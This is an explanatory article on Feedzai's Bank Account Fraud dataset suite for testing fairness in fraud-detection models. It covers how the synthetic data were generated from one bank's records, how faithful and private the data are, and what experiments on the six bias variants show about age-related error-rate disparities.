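# Feedzai's Bank Account Fraud (BAF) datasets for testing fairness in machine learning

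## What the datasets are and why Feedzai made them

The Bank Account Fraud (BAF) suite is a set of six datasets for testing how well, and how fairly, machine-learning models detect fraud in applications for bank accounts. Each dataset is a table of one million applications, one per row. Each application has thirty features, such as the applicant's employment status or the frequency of applications from a given zip code, and a label marking it as fraudulent or legitimate. A generative model trained on a bank's records produced the rows, so the applicants are not real people. Feedzai deliberately added extra biases to five of the six datasets.

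Researchers at Feedzai, a company that builds fraud-detection systems, and at the University of Porto released the BAF suite in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) presented it as the first public suite of tabular datasets to be large, realistic and privacy-preserving at once. They argued that most public datasets consist of images or text, while most high-stakes decisions about people use tabular data. The columns for age, income and employment status can serve as protected attributes, the personal characteristics across which a fairness test compares how people are treated. The researchers' own analysis concentrates on age.

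### The decision and the source data

In account-opening fraud, someone applies for an account under a stolen or invented identity. Once the bank opens the account, the fraudster quickly spends the full credit line or uses the account to receive illicit payments. The bank bears the loss because it cannot trace the fraudster.

A fraud model gives each application a score, and the bank refuses those that score above a threshold. In a false positive, the bank denies an honest person an account and the credit card that comes with it, and loses a customer. Jesus and colleagues treat the denial as a serious harm and point out that the European Union regards holding a bank account as a basic right. In a false negative, the bank accepts a fraudster and loses money directly. According to Jesus and colleagues, a drop of a few percentage points in detection often means millions in fraud losses, which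 leaves little room for fairness methods that greatly reduce accuracy.

The suite derives from private records of online applications to one large consumer bank from February to September. The applicants consented to the storage and processing of their data. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of each month's applications were fraudulent, with higher rates in the later months. The appendix to *FairGBM* (2022), a Feedzai paper on a training algorithm with fairness constraints, describes more fully what appears to be the same dataset, since the length and monthly fraud rates match. It has more than 500,000 rows and 67 features, most of them aggregates such as the number of applications in the past hour. The label is based on what the account holder did over the following few months, by which time fraud has usually become apparent.

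Fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working, so a model trained on year-old data performs poorly on recent applications. Jesus and colleagues therefore train on the first six months and test on the last two. A random split would inflate a model's measured performance by letting it train on data from the test period.

About a fifth of the applications give an age over 50, and roughly 2% of those are fraudulent, against 1% of the rest. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters have a reason to impersonate older people because banks give older customers larger credit lines. If so, the age in a fraudulent row is that of the borrowed or invented identity, and an honest 60-year-old applicant shares a feature with a disproportionate number of fraudulent applications.

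### Selective labels

A bank finds out whether an applicant is a fraudster by opening the account and watching what happens, so it never finds out about the people it turned away. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) explain how this selective labels problem can corrupt account-opening data. If the bank records applications that a model blocked as fraud and trains the next model on them, the next model may learn the first model's mistakes. A fairness test on such data would then count those mistakes as correct answers.

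Jesus and colleagues left out every applicant the bank had already screened out, so the source data contain no guessed labels of this kind. Excluding these applicants could bias the sample, but they say the screening was minimal. It consisted of legal checks, such as those under anti-money-laundering rules, and eligibility checks for the credit card on offer, which was open only to adults resident in one country. They accept that banking regulation makes some selection bias inevitable.

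This seems a fair answer to the worst version of the problem, because neither check is a fraud model whose judgements could carry over into the data. But it relies on Feedzai's own description, since outsiders cannot count the excluded applicants or see whether they were older or poorer than the rest.

### The two measures

Accuracy is a useless measure of performance here because only about 1% of applications are fraudulent, so a model that flags nobody is right about 99% of the time. Jesus and colleagues instead fix the false positive rate (FPR), the share of legitimate applicants flagged as fraudulent, at 5% and measure the true positive rate (TPR), the share of fraudulent applications caught.

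If 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate (FPR) flags 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. If 50 of the fraudulent applications also score above the threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) at 5% FPR is 50%. The model stops half the fraud, even though its accuracy is below 95% and a model that flags nothing would be 99% accurate. It also refuses about ten honest applicants for every fraudster it stops.

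The 5% ceiling comes from business practice. Fraud-detection clients typically set such a limit because a wrongly refused customer may go elsewhere, and Pombal and colleagues add that losing these customers can cost a bank more in total than the fraud it prevents. The exact figure is a convention. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) gives 3% as an example of what a client might require.

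For fairness, the suite's authors use the predictive equality ratio, which divides the lowest group FPR by the highest. Cruz and colleagues write it as

$$\frac{\min_{a} P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\, Y=0]}{\max_{a} P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\, Y=0]}$$

where $A$ is the group, $Y=0$ means that the applicant is legitimate and $\hat{Y}=1$ that the model flags the application. A value of 1 means that honest people in every group run the same risk of refusal.

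Suppose that 1,980 of the 9,900 legitimate applicants above are over 50, and that 198 of the 495 false positives are in this group. Their FPR is 10%. The other 7,920 applicants have 297 false positives, an FPR of 3.75%. The ratio of the two rates is 3.75 / 10 = 0.375, so a legitimate applicant over 50 is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as a younger one, even though the model's overall FPR is exactly at the bank's 5% ceiling.

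Jesus and colleagues chose this measure because flagging is punitive. Someone wrongly flagged loses access to a service, and that loss should not depend on age. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), another Feedzai paper on account-opening fraud, defends the same measure more cautiously, calling it "by no means perfect" but appropriate to a punitive setting. Jesus and colleagues also encourage users of the suite to try other measures.

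Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* that payment fraud detection has no plainly favourable outcome like getting the job in hiring. A blocked payment is an inconvenience or worse, but a missed fraud also hurts the customer whose card was used. They therefore divide fairness measures into those for quality of service (FPR and precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraud) and those for protection (TPR and the share of fraudulent money detected), and recommend weighing both kinds of harm.

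Their audit shows why one measure may not be enough. They trained LightGBM, a widely used algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, on two synthetic sets of card transactions and compared results for men and women. At a common threshold allowing five false alarms per detected fraud, they found significant gaps in service quality but not in protection. When they set the threshold separately for each gender and allowed fewer false alarms, significant gaps in protection appeared. The service gaps appeared only when they divided the difference between men's and women's rates by the larger rate. For FPR, that normalised gap is one minus the predictive equality ratio, so the BAF measure already includes this correction.

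It is less clear how far the argument applies to account opening. When a model misses a fraudulent application, the bank absorbs the loss and the applicant let through is a criminal, so putting honest applicants first is easier to defend. But this reasoning leaves out the person whose identity was stolen. If fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people, a model that misses more fraud under older identities also fails older people, even though they never applied for an account.

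There is also an arithmetical reason to report both sides. Pombal and colleagues use an identity that follows from the definitions of the error rates. For any group with fraud rate $p$ and precision $PPV$,

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot TPR$$

If the fraud rate is 1% among younger applicants and 2% among older ones, close to the rates in the source data, a model with the same precision and TPR for both groups will flag honest older applicants about twice as often as honest younger ones. Its predictive equality ratio will be just under 0.5. Raising the ratio to 1 means giving up equal precision or equal TPR, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which was given up.

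### The datasets then in use

Fairness researchers already had public datasets, but much of their work relied on only a few of them. A survey of 558 articles, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), found 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. Jesus and colleagues object to all three datasets.

Adult comes from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. This does not correspond to any census task, and the cut-off is arbitrary, yet a model's accuracy and measured fairness are both very sensitive to it. *Retiring Adult* (2021) had already traced Adult back to its census sources, found peculiarities that limit how far results on the dataset generalise, and offered newer census datasets as replacements.

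COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica compiled it to audit a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The subject is serious and the data fairly recent, but the label is whether police arrested someone again, which depends on where and whom they police. A model that looks fair by this label may be unfair when judged by actual offending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica also mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, which inflated the recidivism rates. Jesus and colleagues list measurement bias and label leakage (information about the outcome that slips into the inputs) among the dataset's faults. They add that people also influence the decision in criminal justice, so the model's error rates give a poor picture of what happens to defendants.

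Researchers still use COMPAS despite knowing about these faults. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges that COMPAS has no reliable ground truth but still reports results on it, because the paper improves on a method that was first tested on COMPAS. Long-used benchmarks are hard to abandon because researchers would lose the comparison with earlier results.

German Credit describes people who applied to a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The data is old, but a bigger problem is that it doesn't reliably record the applicants' sex, which many papers have used as their protected attribute. The original documentation implied that a column combining sex with marital status showed each applicant's sex, but one of its codes covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. The sample also includes only people the bank had judged creditworthy and granted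 a loan, so it has the selective labels problem in a stronger form than the BAF source data.

Public fraud datasets had different gaps, and Jesus and colleagues discuss two examples. One contains about 300,000 European card transactions from September 2013, but its publishers replaced the original features with mathematical combinations labelled V1, V2 and so on, so nobody can tell what those columns represent. The other, a synthetic set of mobile payments, has readable features but no protected attributes. Their list was not complete. Kamalaruban and colleagues audited two other transaction datasets that record age and gender, one of which, from IBM, dates from 2021. Simulators produced both, though, and neither covers account opening.

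### Results that nobody else could check

Feedzai's own research gave it another reason to publish. Its researchers had been testing fairness methods on a private account-opening dataset of about 500,000 rows since at least 2020, when *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* appeared. Cruz and colleagues compared a standard search for the best model settings with one that also rewarded a high predictive equality ratio. On test data, the standard search selected models that caught 68.4% of fraud with an average ratio of 0.35. The fairness-aware search lowered fraud detection to 64.0% and raised the ratio to 0.74. They estimated that this would have led the bank to approve 411 more legitimate older applicants a month.

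Other researchers could not rerun this experiment, so Cruz and colleagues repeated it on three public datasets, including Adult and COMPAS.

The substitution matters because methods do not rank the same way on every dataset, as results in *FairGBM* indicate. On a modern census dataset from *Retiring Adult*, an established fairness method called grid search matched the accuracy of the new algorithm, FairGBM, at 81.8% against 81.7%. On the bank's data, grid search caught only 23.7% of fraud, compared with 65.9% for FairGBM, although grid search had the higher fairness score. A second established method could not be used on the bank's data because it returns only a yes or no at a fixed cut-off, so it cannot be adjusted to a 5% FPR. Someone choosing a method from the census results alone would have missed both problems, and the data that exposed them belonged to a client.

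Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues again used the private records in *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023). In a footnote, they explain that client privacy prevented them from giving further details and refer readers to BAF, which they describe as "generated to be faithful" to the data they used.

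## How the synthetic data were generated, and how faithful and private they are

Feedzai could not publish the bank's records, so Jesus and colleagues trained a generative model on a disguised copy of them and published rows the model produced.

### From bank records to a million synthetic rows

The researchers first reduced the number of columns, because a generator learns a smaller table faster and better, and because fewer columns make it harder for an outsider to identify an applicant. They trained 200 LightGBM models with randomly chosen settings, took the five best and listed the 30 features that each used most often to split the data. The five lists together contained 43 features, and the researchers removed 13 by hand, keeping those that were more expressive, easier to interpret and less redundant.

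This procedure may give tree-based models an advantage on the suite. When Jesus and colleagues repeated the ranking with other algorithms, 24 of the final 30 features were also important for single decision trees and 21 for random forests, which combine many trees. Only 15 were important for logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. If LightGBM beats a linear model on BAF, part of the reason may be that LightGBM was used to help select the features.

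To disguise the data, the researchers then added random noise to every column, including the categorical ones, and replaced exact ages and incomes with categories. Li (2026), who used the base dataset for an outside modelling project, lists income as a quantile and age as a ten-year band, so 20 means 20 to 29. Jesus and colleagues define the older group as over 50, but applying a strict "greater than 50" to the band codes would put everyone aged 50 to 59 in the younger group. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), another Feedzai paper, describes the older group as 50 and above.

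The generator itself is a CTGAN, a generative adversarial network designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. It consists of two models trained against each other: a generator that turns random numbers into rows, and a critic that scores rows for how real they look. Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, describe the training step by step:

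1. Before training, the program fits a mixture of bell curves to each numerical column and sorts the values into bins accordingly, which helps with columns that have several peaks.
2. In each round it picks a column and a value, such as "fraudulent" in the label column, and asks the generator for a row with that value. It also draws a real row with the same value.
3. The critic scores both rows. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap between its average scores for real and synthetic rows, with a penalty that keeps the contest stable.
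4. Training then adjusts the generator so that its rows earn higher scores and contain the requested values. The generator never sees a real row and learns only from the critic's reactions.

A CTGAN tends to overproduce rare values because the program requests them more often than they occur in the real data. Zuo and colleagues found this on all six financial datasets they tried. In the worst case, borrowers in financial distress made up 6.7% of the real rows and 33% of the synthetic ones.

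With fraud at about 1% of applications, Jesus and colleagues had reason to expect the same trouble. No available generator could model time directly, so they added the month of application as an ordinary column. They trained 70 CTGANs with different settings, some on data with the share of fraud raised to 5%, 10% or 20%. Each took about four and a half hours on average. They drew 2.5 million rows from a generator and kept one million, chosen so that each month's volume and fraud rate roughly matched the source data.

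Twenty of the 70 generators could not supply such a sample, even with 2.5 times as many rows as needed. This test can expose a bad generator, but passing it is weak evidence of a good one, because the researchers selected rows to make BAF's monthly fraud rates look right.

Finally, the researchers computed an identifier from the values in each row and used it to remove any row that matched a real record or repeated one elsewhere in the suite. They also replaced the values of some categorical columns with codes. Li lists seven codes for employment status, including "CA", but doesn't explain what they mean. A fairness test on that column can therefore show that a model refuses one group more often, but not whether that group is students, pensioners or the unemployed.

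### How closely the data resemble the source

To evaluate the generated data, Jesus and colleagues trained fraud models on source or synthetic data, tested them on either, and measured the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate.

| Training data | Test data | Chosen generator | Chosen generator, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 75.4% (no generator involved) | – |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 54.8% | 56.0% |
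| Synthetic | Source | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Source | Synthetic | 44.2% | 37.2% |

The paper does not explain the difference between the two versions. A diagram in the conference version by Jesus and colleagues shows the noise being added before the generator is trained with the best settings from the search. The anonymised figures therefore probably describe the published data, and the other figures probably describe the same settings without noise.

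The usual way to check a synthetic dataset is to train a model on it and test the model on real data. A model trained only on synthetic applications caught 62.7% of real fraud, about 13 percentage points less than a model trained on real applications, so the synthetic data preserve much of the signal needed to detect real fraud.

The synthetic data did worse in the reverse test, where a model trained on the bank's records caught only 37.2% of synthetic fraud. Random flagging would catch 5%, so the synthetic fraud clearly shares some patterns with real fraud, but the model still missed most of it. A model trained on synthetic rows caught 56.0%. The gap of almost 19 points suggests that the generator introduced patterns that a model can learn from BAF but that are absent from the bank's data.

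The 56.0% figure indicates how hard the task is for users of the suite, and Alves and colleagues later got a similar 57.9% with a different split of the months. It is a weak measure of realism, since a generator could score highly by making fraud unnaturally easy to spot. Jesus and colleagues nevertheless chose the winning generator by this score, reasoning that users will both train and test on synthetic data. One of the runners-up produced better training data for detecting real fraud, with 65.3% against the winner's 63.1%. The winner did come first among the top five in the reverse test, so it was not a bad choice for realism.

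Most of the other generators were much worse. The average synthetic-on-synthetic score was 26.5%, and some scored close to random guessing. Jesus and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds, so gaps of a point or two, such as the one between 54.8% and 56.0%, mean little.

They also compared the columns. For each feature they measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the shares of source and synthetic rows that fall at or below any given value. The average was 0.074 for the chosen generator and 0.125 for its anonymised version, which is no better than the average across generators (0.127). For a typical anonymised feature, the two shares differ by about 12 percentage points at the value where they are furthest apart. The correlations between features differed from those in the source by 0.018 on average, or 0.021 after anonymisation.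 These measures cover only one or two columns at a time, so they can miss errors in the combinations of several features that tree models use.

A correlation error of 0.02 is also larger than it sounds, because no single feature correlates strongly with fraud. Across the 25 numerical features that Jesus and colleagues list, the correlation with the fraud label has an average strength of about 0.03 in the source data and changes by an average of 0.011 in the synthetic data. They write that most of these correlations became slightly weaker, which might explain the lower scores. In their figures, however, 14 became stronger and nine weaker. The lower scores might instead reflect the two strongest correlations, which weakened most, from 0.090 to 0.050 and from 0.089 to 0.037. Two correlations changed sign, although they report only one, and both are close to zero.

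Some values are impossible. Li reports that one column, the average number of applications per hour over the previous six hours, ranges from −211 to 24,763. Either the generator or the added noise could have produced the negative rates. They probably have little effect on comparisons of algorithms, but they make single rows risky to interpret.

For a fairness benchmark, it matters most that models treat the two age groups as they would on the source data. In the base dataset, older applicants make up 23% of the rows, against about 20% in the source, and their fraud rate is twice that of younger applicants, as in the source. Jesus and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the predictive equality ratio on source and synthetic data, but there is some indirect evidence that it is similar. The model that Alves and colleagues trained on BAF has a ratio of 0.33, close to the average of 0.35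 that Cruz and colleagues got from a standard search on private data. The studies differ in their samples and settings, so the close match may be partly luck.

### What the privacy guarantee is worth

Jesus and colleagues describe the suite as privacy-preserving and say that the noise enforces a differential privacy budget. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how far one person's record can influence what a data holder publishes. In the standard definition, which Zuo and colleagues give, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

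$$\Pr(M(d) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr(M(d') \in S) + \delta$$

for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs. The privacy budget is $\epsilon$. If $\delta$ is zero and $\epsilon$ is 1, adding a person's record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, so an observer learns little about whether that person was in the data. At $\epsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000. Zuo and colleagues treat budgets of 1, 5 and 10 as high, medium and low protection.

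The Laplace mechanism, which Jesus and colleagues used, achieves this by adding a random number to each value. The number comes from a distribution that peaks sharply at zero, with an average size, or scale, of

$$b = \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}$$

where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the value. More noise means a smaller $\epsilon$ and more privacy.

Jesus and colleagues report a noise scale of $10^{-4}$ but no value for $\epsilon$. They describe the budget as the inverse of the noise scale, which is correct if the sensitivity is 1, as it is for a column scaled to run from 0 to 1. On that assumption,

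$$\epsilon = \frac{\Delta}{b} = \frac{1}{10^{-4}} = 10{,}000$$

for a single column. The factor $e^{10{,}000}$ is a number with more than 4,300 digits, so the formal guarantee rules out practically nothing. Budgets also add up across columns, which makes the total for a whole record larger still. In practical terms, the noise would shift each value by an average of one ten-thousandth of its column's range. For the number of months at the current address, which spans about 34 years in the published data, that is roughly a day.

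This calculation depends on how the researchers scaled the features, which they do not report. If they added the same noise to unscaled columns, the privacy guarantee would be even weaker for columns with wide ranges. For example, a count of applications that runs into the thousands would have an $\epsilon$ in the tens of millions. Only a column with a range far narrower than 1 would get meaningful protection.

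Jesus and colleagues picked this noise scale after tuning 100 LightGBM models at each of several noise levels. At the chosen level, the TPR on noisy data fell from about 75% to 70%, a surprisingly large drop given that noise of one part in ten thousand should hardly affect most models. The separate noise on categorical columns may have caused the drop, many values may be crowded into a small part of their column's range, or the noise may have been scaled differently. The figure of 10,000 is best treated as a rough indication of how weak the guarantee probably is.

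The steps before and after adding the noise fall outside any differential privacy guarantee it provides. Further processing of differentially private data doesn't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private records again, but Jesus and colleagues used them again to choose features, match monthly fraud rates and remove duplicates. The duplicate filter also gives only modest protection, because a synthetic row that differs from a real record in a single field passes it. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) argues more generally against judging privacy by how much synthetic rows resemble real ones, and presents attacks on datasets described as "truly anonymous".

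Jesus and colleagues rely on more than noise to protect privacy. They point out that the source data had already been anonymised and that most features are aggregates, which reveal little about any one person. They have also withheld the generator, which makes an attack harder. They concede that re-identification is "still a potential issue" without theoretical guarantees. They say they tried generators trained with differential privacy, but the resulting data were of little use.

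Later work partly supports that last point. Zuo and colleagues built a differentially private CTGAN, adding noise to the critic's training and closing privacy leaks that earlier versions had not accounted for. They trained classifiers on its output and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. At a privacy budget of 1, the private version did worse than the ordinary CTGAN on all six datasets, with a drop from 0.670 to 0.523 on the worst. At a budget of 10, the loss was below 0.04 on five of the six, and the private version did slightly better on two of those five. A real privacy guarantee may therefore reduce the data's usefulness less today than Jesus and colleagues found in 2022. But the rarest class in those six datasets made up 6.7% of rows, and fraud at 1% is harder to preserve under noise.

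Evidence from attacks on other synthetic data is mixed. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Zuo and colleagues' attack did about as well as guessing, with or without differential privacy. They warn that this result is not reassuring, because the attack could not distinguish strong protection from none. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) reports attacks on six kinds of generator, including CTGAN. A generator with built-in differential privacy resisted them best. Another kind of attack uses known facts about a person to infer an unknown one. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) found that CTGAN copies of several datasets made this no easier than the real data did.

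No independent attack on BAF itself appears to have been published. The practical risk to applicants is probably low because the features are aggregated, the categories are coarse and the generator is unavailable. These are ordinary precautions, though, and a bank releasing its own data in the same way could not cite the noise as a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

### What outsiders can check, and what the data are for

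Feedzai's public repository, *Bank Account Fraud (BAF) Tabular Dataset Suite*, links to the data on Kaggle and includes a datasheet summarising the datasets and two notebooks of code. One notebook draws the six datasets from a larger synthetic sample, and the other trains the LightGBM models from the paper's main experiment. Outsiders can rerun both notebooks but cannot repeat any fidelity test that involves the source data, so the evidence that BAF resembles a real bank's applications comes from Feedzai alone.

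Even a perfect copy would have inherited any wrong answers in the source data, because applicants filled in many of the fields themselves. Jesus and colleagues know of no way to correct for fraudsters who lied or honest people who made mistakes.

BAF's creators ask researchers to use the suite only to evaluate machine-learning methods and fairness interventions. They warn banks against using a model trained on BAF to screen real applicants, because fraud changes quickly and depends on context, so the model might miss fraud or make biased decisions. By their own figures, even at the bank that supplied the source data, a model trained on the anonymised synthetic rows would have missed 37% of fraud, compared with 25% for one trained on the real records.

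## The six datasets and what controlled experiments show

A model can treat older applicants worse than younger ones because older applicants are few, because fraud is more common under older identities, or because the features separate honest from fraudulent applications less clearly for them. These conditions tend to occur together in a bank's records, so Jesus and colleagues varied them across six datasets. They took the conditions from Pombal and colleagues, who had tested them by adding artificial columns to real bank data.

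### The three biases

Group size disparity means that the groups are not equally large. With $N$ groups,

$$P[A=a] \neq \frac{1}{N}$$

for at least one group $a$. The source data meet this definition because only about a fifth of the applicants are over 50.

Prevalence disparity means that the fraud rate depends on the group:

$$P[Y] \neq P[Y \mid A=a]$$

where $Y$ is the fraud label. An example is the doubled fraud rate among applications that give an older age.

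Separability disparity means that the features reveal fraud better in one group than in another. Jesus and colleagues illustrate it with cash machines. Suppose that people aged 20 to 40 more often withdraw money in dark places, where criminals can more easily clone their cards. A column recording whether the machine is lit would then help a model detect fraud in that age group but not in the others. They define the bias as

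$$P[X,Y] \neq P[X,Y \mid A=a]$$

where $X$ stands for the features. This formula is looser than the idea behind it, since it also holds whenever the fraud rates differ. Pombal and colleagues use a narrower condition:

$$P[X \mid Y] \neq P[X \mid Y, A=a]$$

This condition compares fraudulent applications only with fraudulent ones and legitimate applications only with legitimate ones, so it can hold even if every group has the same fraud rate. The paper's example is a score for how likely an email address is to be fake. If fraudsters mostly use fake addresses when they impersonate older people, the score will predict fraud better among older applicants.

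### How the datasets differ

To create the first two biases, Jesus and colleagues sampled more or fewer rows from the generator's output for a given age group and label. For the third, they added two columns of random numbers to Variants III and V, drawn from bell-shaped distributions whose centres depend on the row's age group and label. These columns make fraudulent and legitimate rows easier to tell apart among younger applicants, but not among older ones.

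| Dataset | Share of applicants, younger / older | Fraud rate, younger / older | Added columns | Deliberate change in the two test months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | None | None |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | None | None |
| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | None | None |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Two, which make fraud easier to detect among younger applicants | None |
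| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7% in training | None | Fraud rate becomes 1.5% in both groups |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Two, as in Variant III | The columns stop favouring younger applicants |

The paper's summary also gives a global fraud rate of 1.8%, which is probably a mistake because the group rates in the base dataset average 1.1%.

Variant IV simulates a bank that trains its model on data collected in a biased way, then applies it to a population without that bias. Variant V simulates fraudsters who learn to evade a feature that used to expose them.

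Few pairs of datasets differ in only one respect. Compared with the base dataset, Variant I has a smaller older group and equal fraud rates across groups, while Variant II changes both group sizes and fraud rates. The closest pairs are Variants II and IV and Variants III and V, which differ mainly in the test months. The suite also lacks a neutral dataset with equal groups, equal fraud rates and no added columns, though a user can make one by deleting the two added columns from Variant III.

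The two noise columns are easy to delete, which is also a weakness of the separability test. In a real bank, a difference in separability would probably be spread over many related features, such as address history and email checks, so no one could remove it by dropping two columns.

All six datasets come from the same generator, so any bias or quirk in the base dataset carries over to the variants, except where they were deliberately changed. A method that does well on all six has therefore been tested only on variations of one dataset, which is based on one bank's customers.

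### The earlier experiment on real bank records

Pombal and colleagues added an artificial protected attribute to more than 500,000 real account applications. This column assigned each applicant to group A or group B, and the researchers controlled how it related to fraud and to the other features. They generated ten random versions of the added columns for each bias condition.

The researchers trained six kinds of algorithm on every version, each with the same 50 randomly chosen configurations: LightGBM, the similar XGBoost, random forests, single decision trees, logistic regression and a neural network. All were fairness-blind, optimising performance without any fairness constraint. The researchers trained them with and without access to the group column. For each version, they looked at the configuration that caught the most fraud at a 5% false positive rate (FPR), since a bank would probably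 deploy that one. They counted a ratio of group error rates between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, following a rule of thumb from US employment law.

**Group size.** When applicants were assigned to groups at random, the models were fair on average, even if one group made up 99% of applicants. But the results varied widely between the ten versions, and some models were unfair to one group or the other by chance. The test data covers two of the eight months and contains roughly 125,000 applications, so a group of 1% has about 1,250 members. At a 5% FPR, about 62 of them are false positives, and chance alone will typically move that number by about eight. With that much variation, it is unsurprising that at least one of ten versions has a ratio outside the fair range.

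When fraud was two or four times as prevalent in group A as in group B, the model flagged honest members of group A more often than those of group B and missed fraudsters in group A less often. Either withholding the group column from the model or equalising the fraud rates in the data balanced the error rates.

The test was unusually easy for the first remedy because the researchers had linked the group column only to the fraud label. Honest members of A and B therefore had the same distribution of real features, so a model without the group column must flag them at the same rate, apart from chance. Age is different because other columns, such as employment status, can reveal it.

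In the separability condition, two extra columns made fraud easier to detect in group B. Models flagged a larger share of honest applicants in group A than in group B, and missed a larger share of fraudsters. Equalising the fraud rates didn't help because they were already equal. Withholding the group column widened the FPR gap, probably because the model could no longer learn that the extra columns were informative for only one group. Random forests, the fairest algorithm under the other biases, were the most unfair and the most erratic under this one.

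**Noisy labels.** Pombal and colleagues also simulated the selective labels problem, in which a bank's past refusals become labels for its next model. They relabelled some honest members of group A as fraudsters in the training data until A's fraud rate appeared to be twice B's, but left the test labels correct. Models then flagged honest members of A more often than those of B. The gap was larger than when A's true fraud rate was twice B's, because the false labels also made the models less precise for A. In a second test, A's true fraud rate was twice B's, and the researchers relabelled some of A's fraudsters as honest until the two groups' labelled rates matched. This tended to balance both kinds of error between the groups, so mislabelling can either harm or help a group.

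Later work on other data supports the findings on group size and labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) injected biases into the training data of seven public datasets, repeated each training run ten times and tested the models on unaltered data. Removing some or even all of a disadvantaged group from the training data caused less discrimination than the literature usually suggests. Wrong labels did more damage, especially when combined with proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. The study used real groups, such as women or African-American defendants, so its result on group size is harder to dismiss than one based on randomly assigned groups.

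### One hundred models on each dataset

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 LightGBM models with different settings on each of the six BAF datasets. They tested only fairness-blind models and left fairness-aware methods for users of the datasets to test.

On the base dataset, the best-performing models had a predictive equality ratio of about 0.3. If $f$ is the FPR for older applicants, the rate for younger ones is $0.3f$, and the two must average 5%:

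$$0.23f + 0.77(0.3f) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{0.05}{0.461} \approx 0.108$$

The models therefore flag about 11% of honest older applicants and about 3% of honest younger ones. Older people make up less than a quarter of applicants but about half of those wrongly refused.

Many models were fairer on Variant I, where fraud is equally common in both age groups, but their ratios were also more spread out. Jesus and colleagues don't explain the spread, but chance in the test data can explain little of it. Only 10% of applicants are older, but the test months still contain at least 19,000 of them. At an FPR of 5%, random variation would typically change that group's rate by only about 3% of its value. The models' settings are a more likely cause, in which case a bank could find a fairer model on this dataset just by trying more settings.

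On Variant II, the models were about as fair as on the base dataset. Jesus and colleagues call this surprising because Variant II has a much wider gap in fraud rates. On Variant III, the added columns helped models catch more fraud, but the models were again about as fair as on the base dataset. Equal group sizes and equal fraud rates did not prevent a large disparity when fraud was easier to detect among the young.

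### How much the fraud rates explain

The identity linking FPR to fraud rate, precision and TPR helps to interpret these ratios. Chouldechova used it in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to explain why COMPAS had unequal error rates for black and white defendants despite roughly equal precision. The two groups had different reoffending rates in the data, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

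Written as a ratio between the two age groups, with $p$ for the fraud rate and $PPV$ for precision, it becomes

$$\frac{FPR_{young}}{FPR_{old}} = \frac{p_{young}/(1-p_{young})}{p_{old}/(1-p_{old})} \cdot \frac{(1-PPV_{young})/PPV_{young}}{(1-PPV_{old})/PPV_{old}} \cdot \frac{TPR_{young}}{TPR_{old}}$$

If precision and TPR are the same for both groups, the last two factors equal 1 and the fraud rates alone determine the ratio. With the base dataset's doubled fraud rate among older applicants, it is about 0.50, as in the source data. For Variant II, it is

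$$\frac{0.004/0.996}{0.019/0.981} \approx 0.21$$

The observed ratio is near 0.3 in both cases, so precision, TPR or both must differ between the age groups.

On the base dataset, the models are less fair than the fraud rates alone would imply. The other two factors must multiply to about 0.6 to bring the ratio down from 0.50 to 0.3. If precision were equal, the models would have to catch about 1.65 times as large a share of fraud among older applicants, for example 66% against 40%. If TPR were equal, they would have to produce about 1.65 times as many false alarms per detected fraudster among older applicants. Jesus and colleagues do not report precision or TPR by age, so their results don't show how much each factor contributes. The experiment by Pombal and colleagues suggests that higher TPR for the older group at least partly explains the gap, since their models missed a smaller share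 of fraud in the group where fraud was more common.

On Variant II, the gap is reversed. The models are fairer than they could be if precision and TPR were equal across age groups, so they must have lower precision or higher TPR for younger applicants. Lower precision is more likely, because only one in 250 younger applications is fraudulent, so most alarms in that group will be false.

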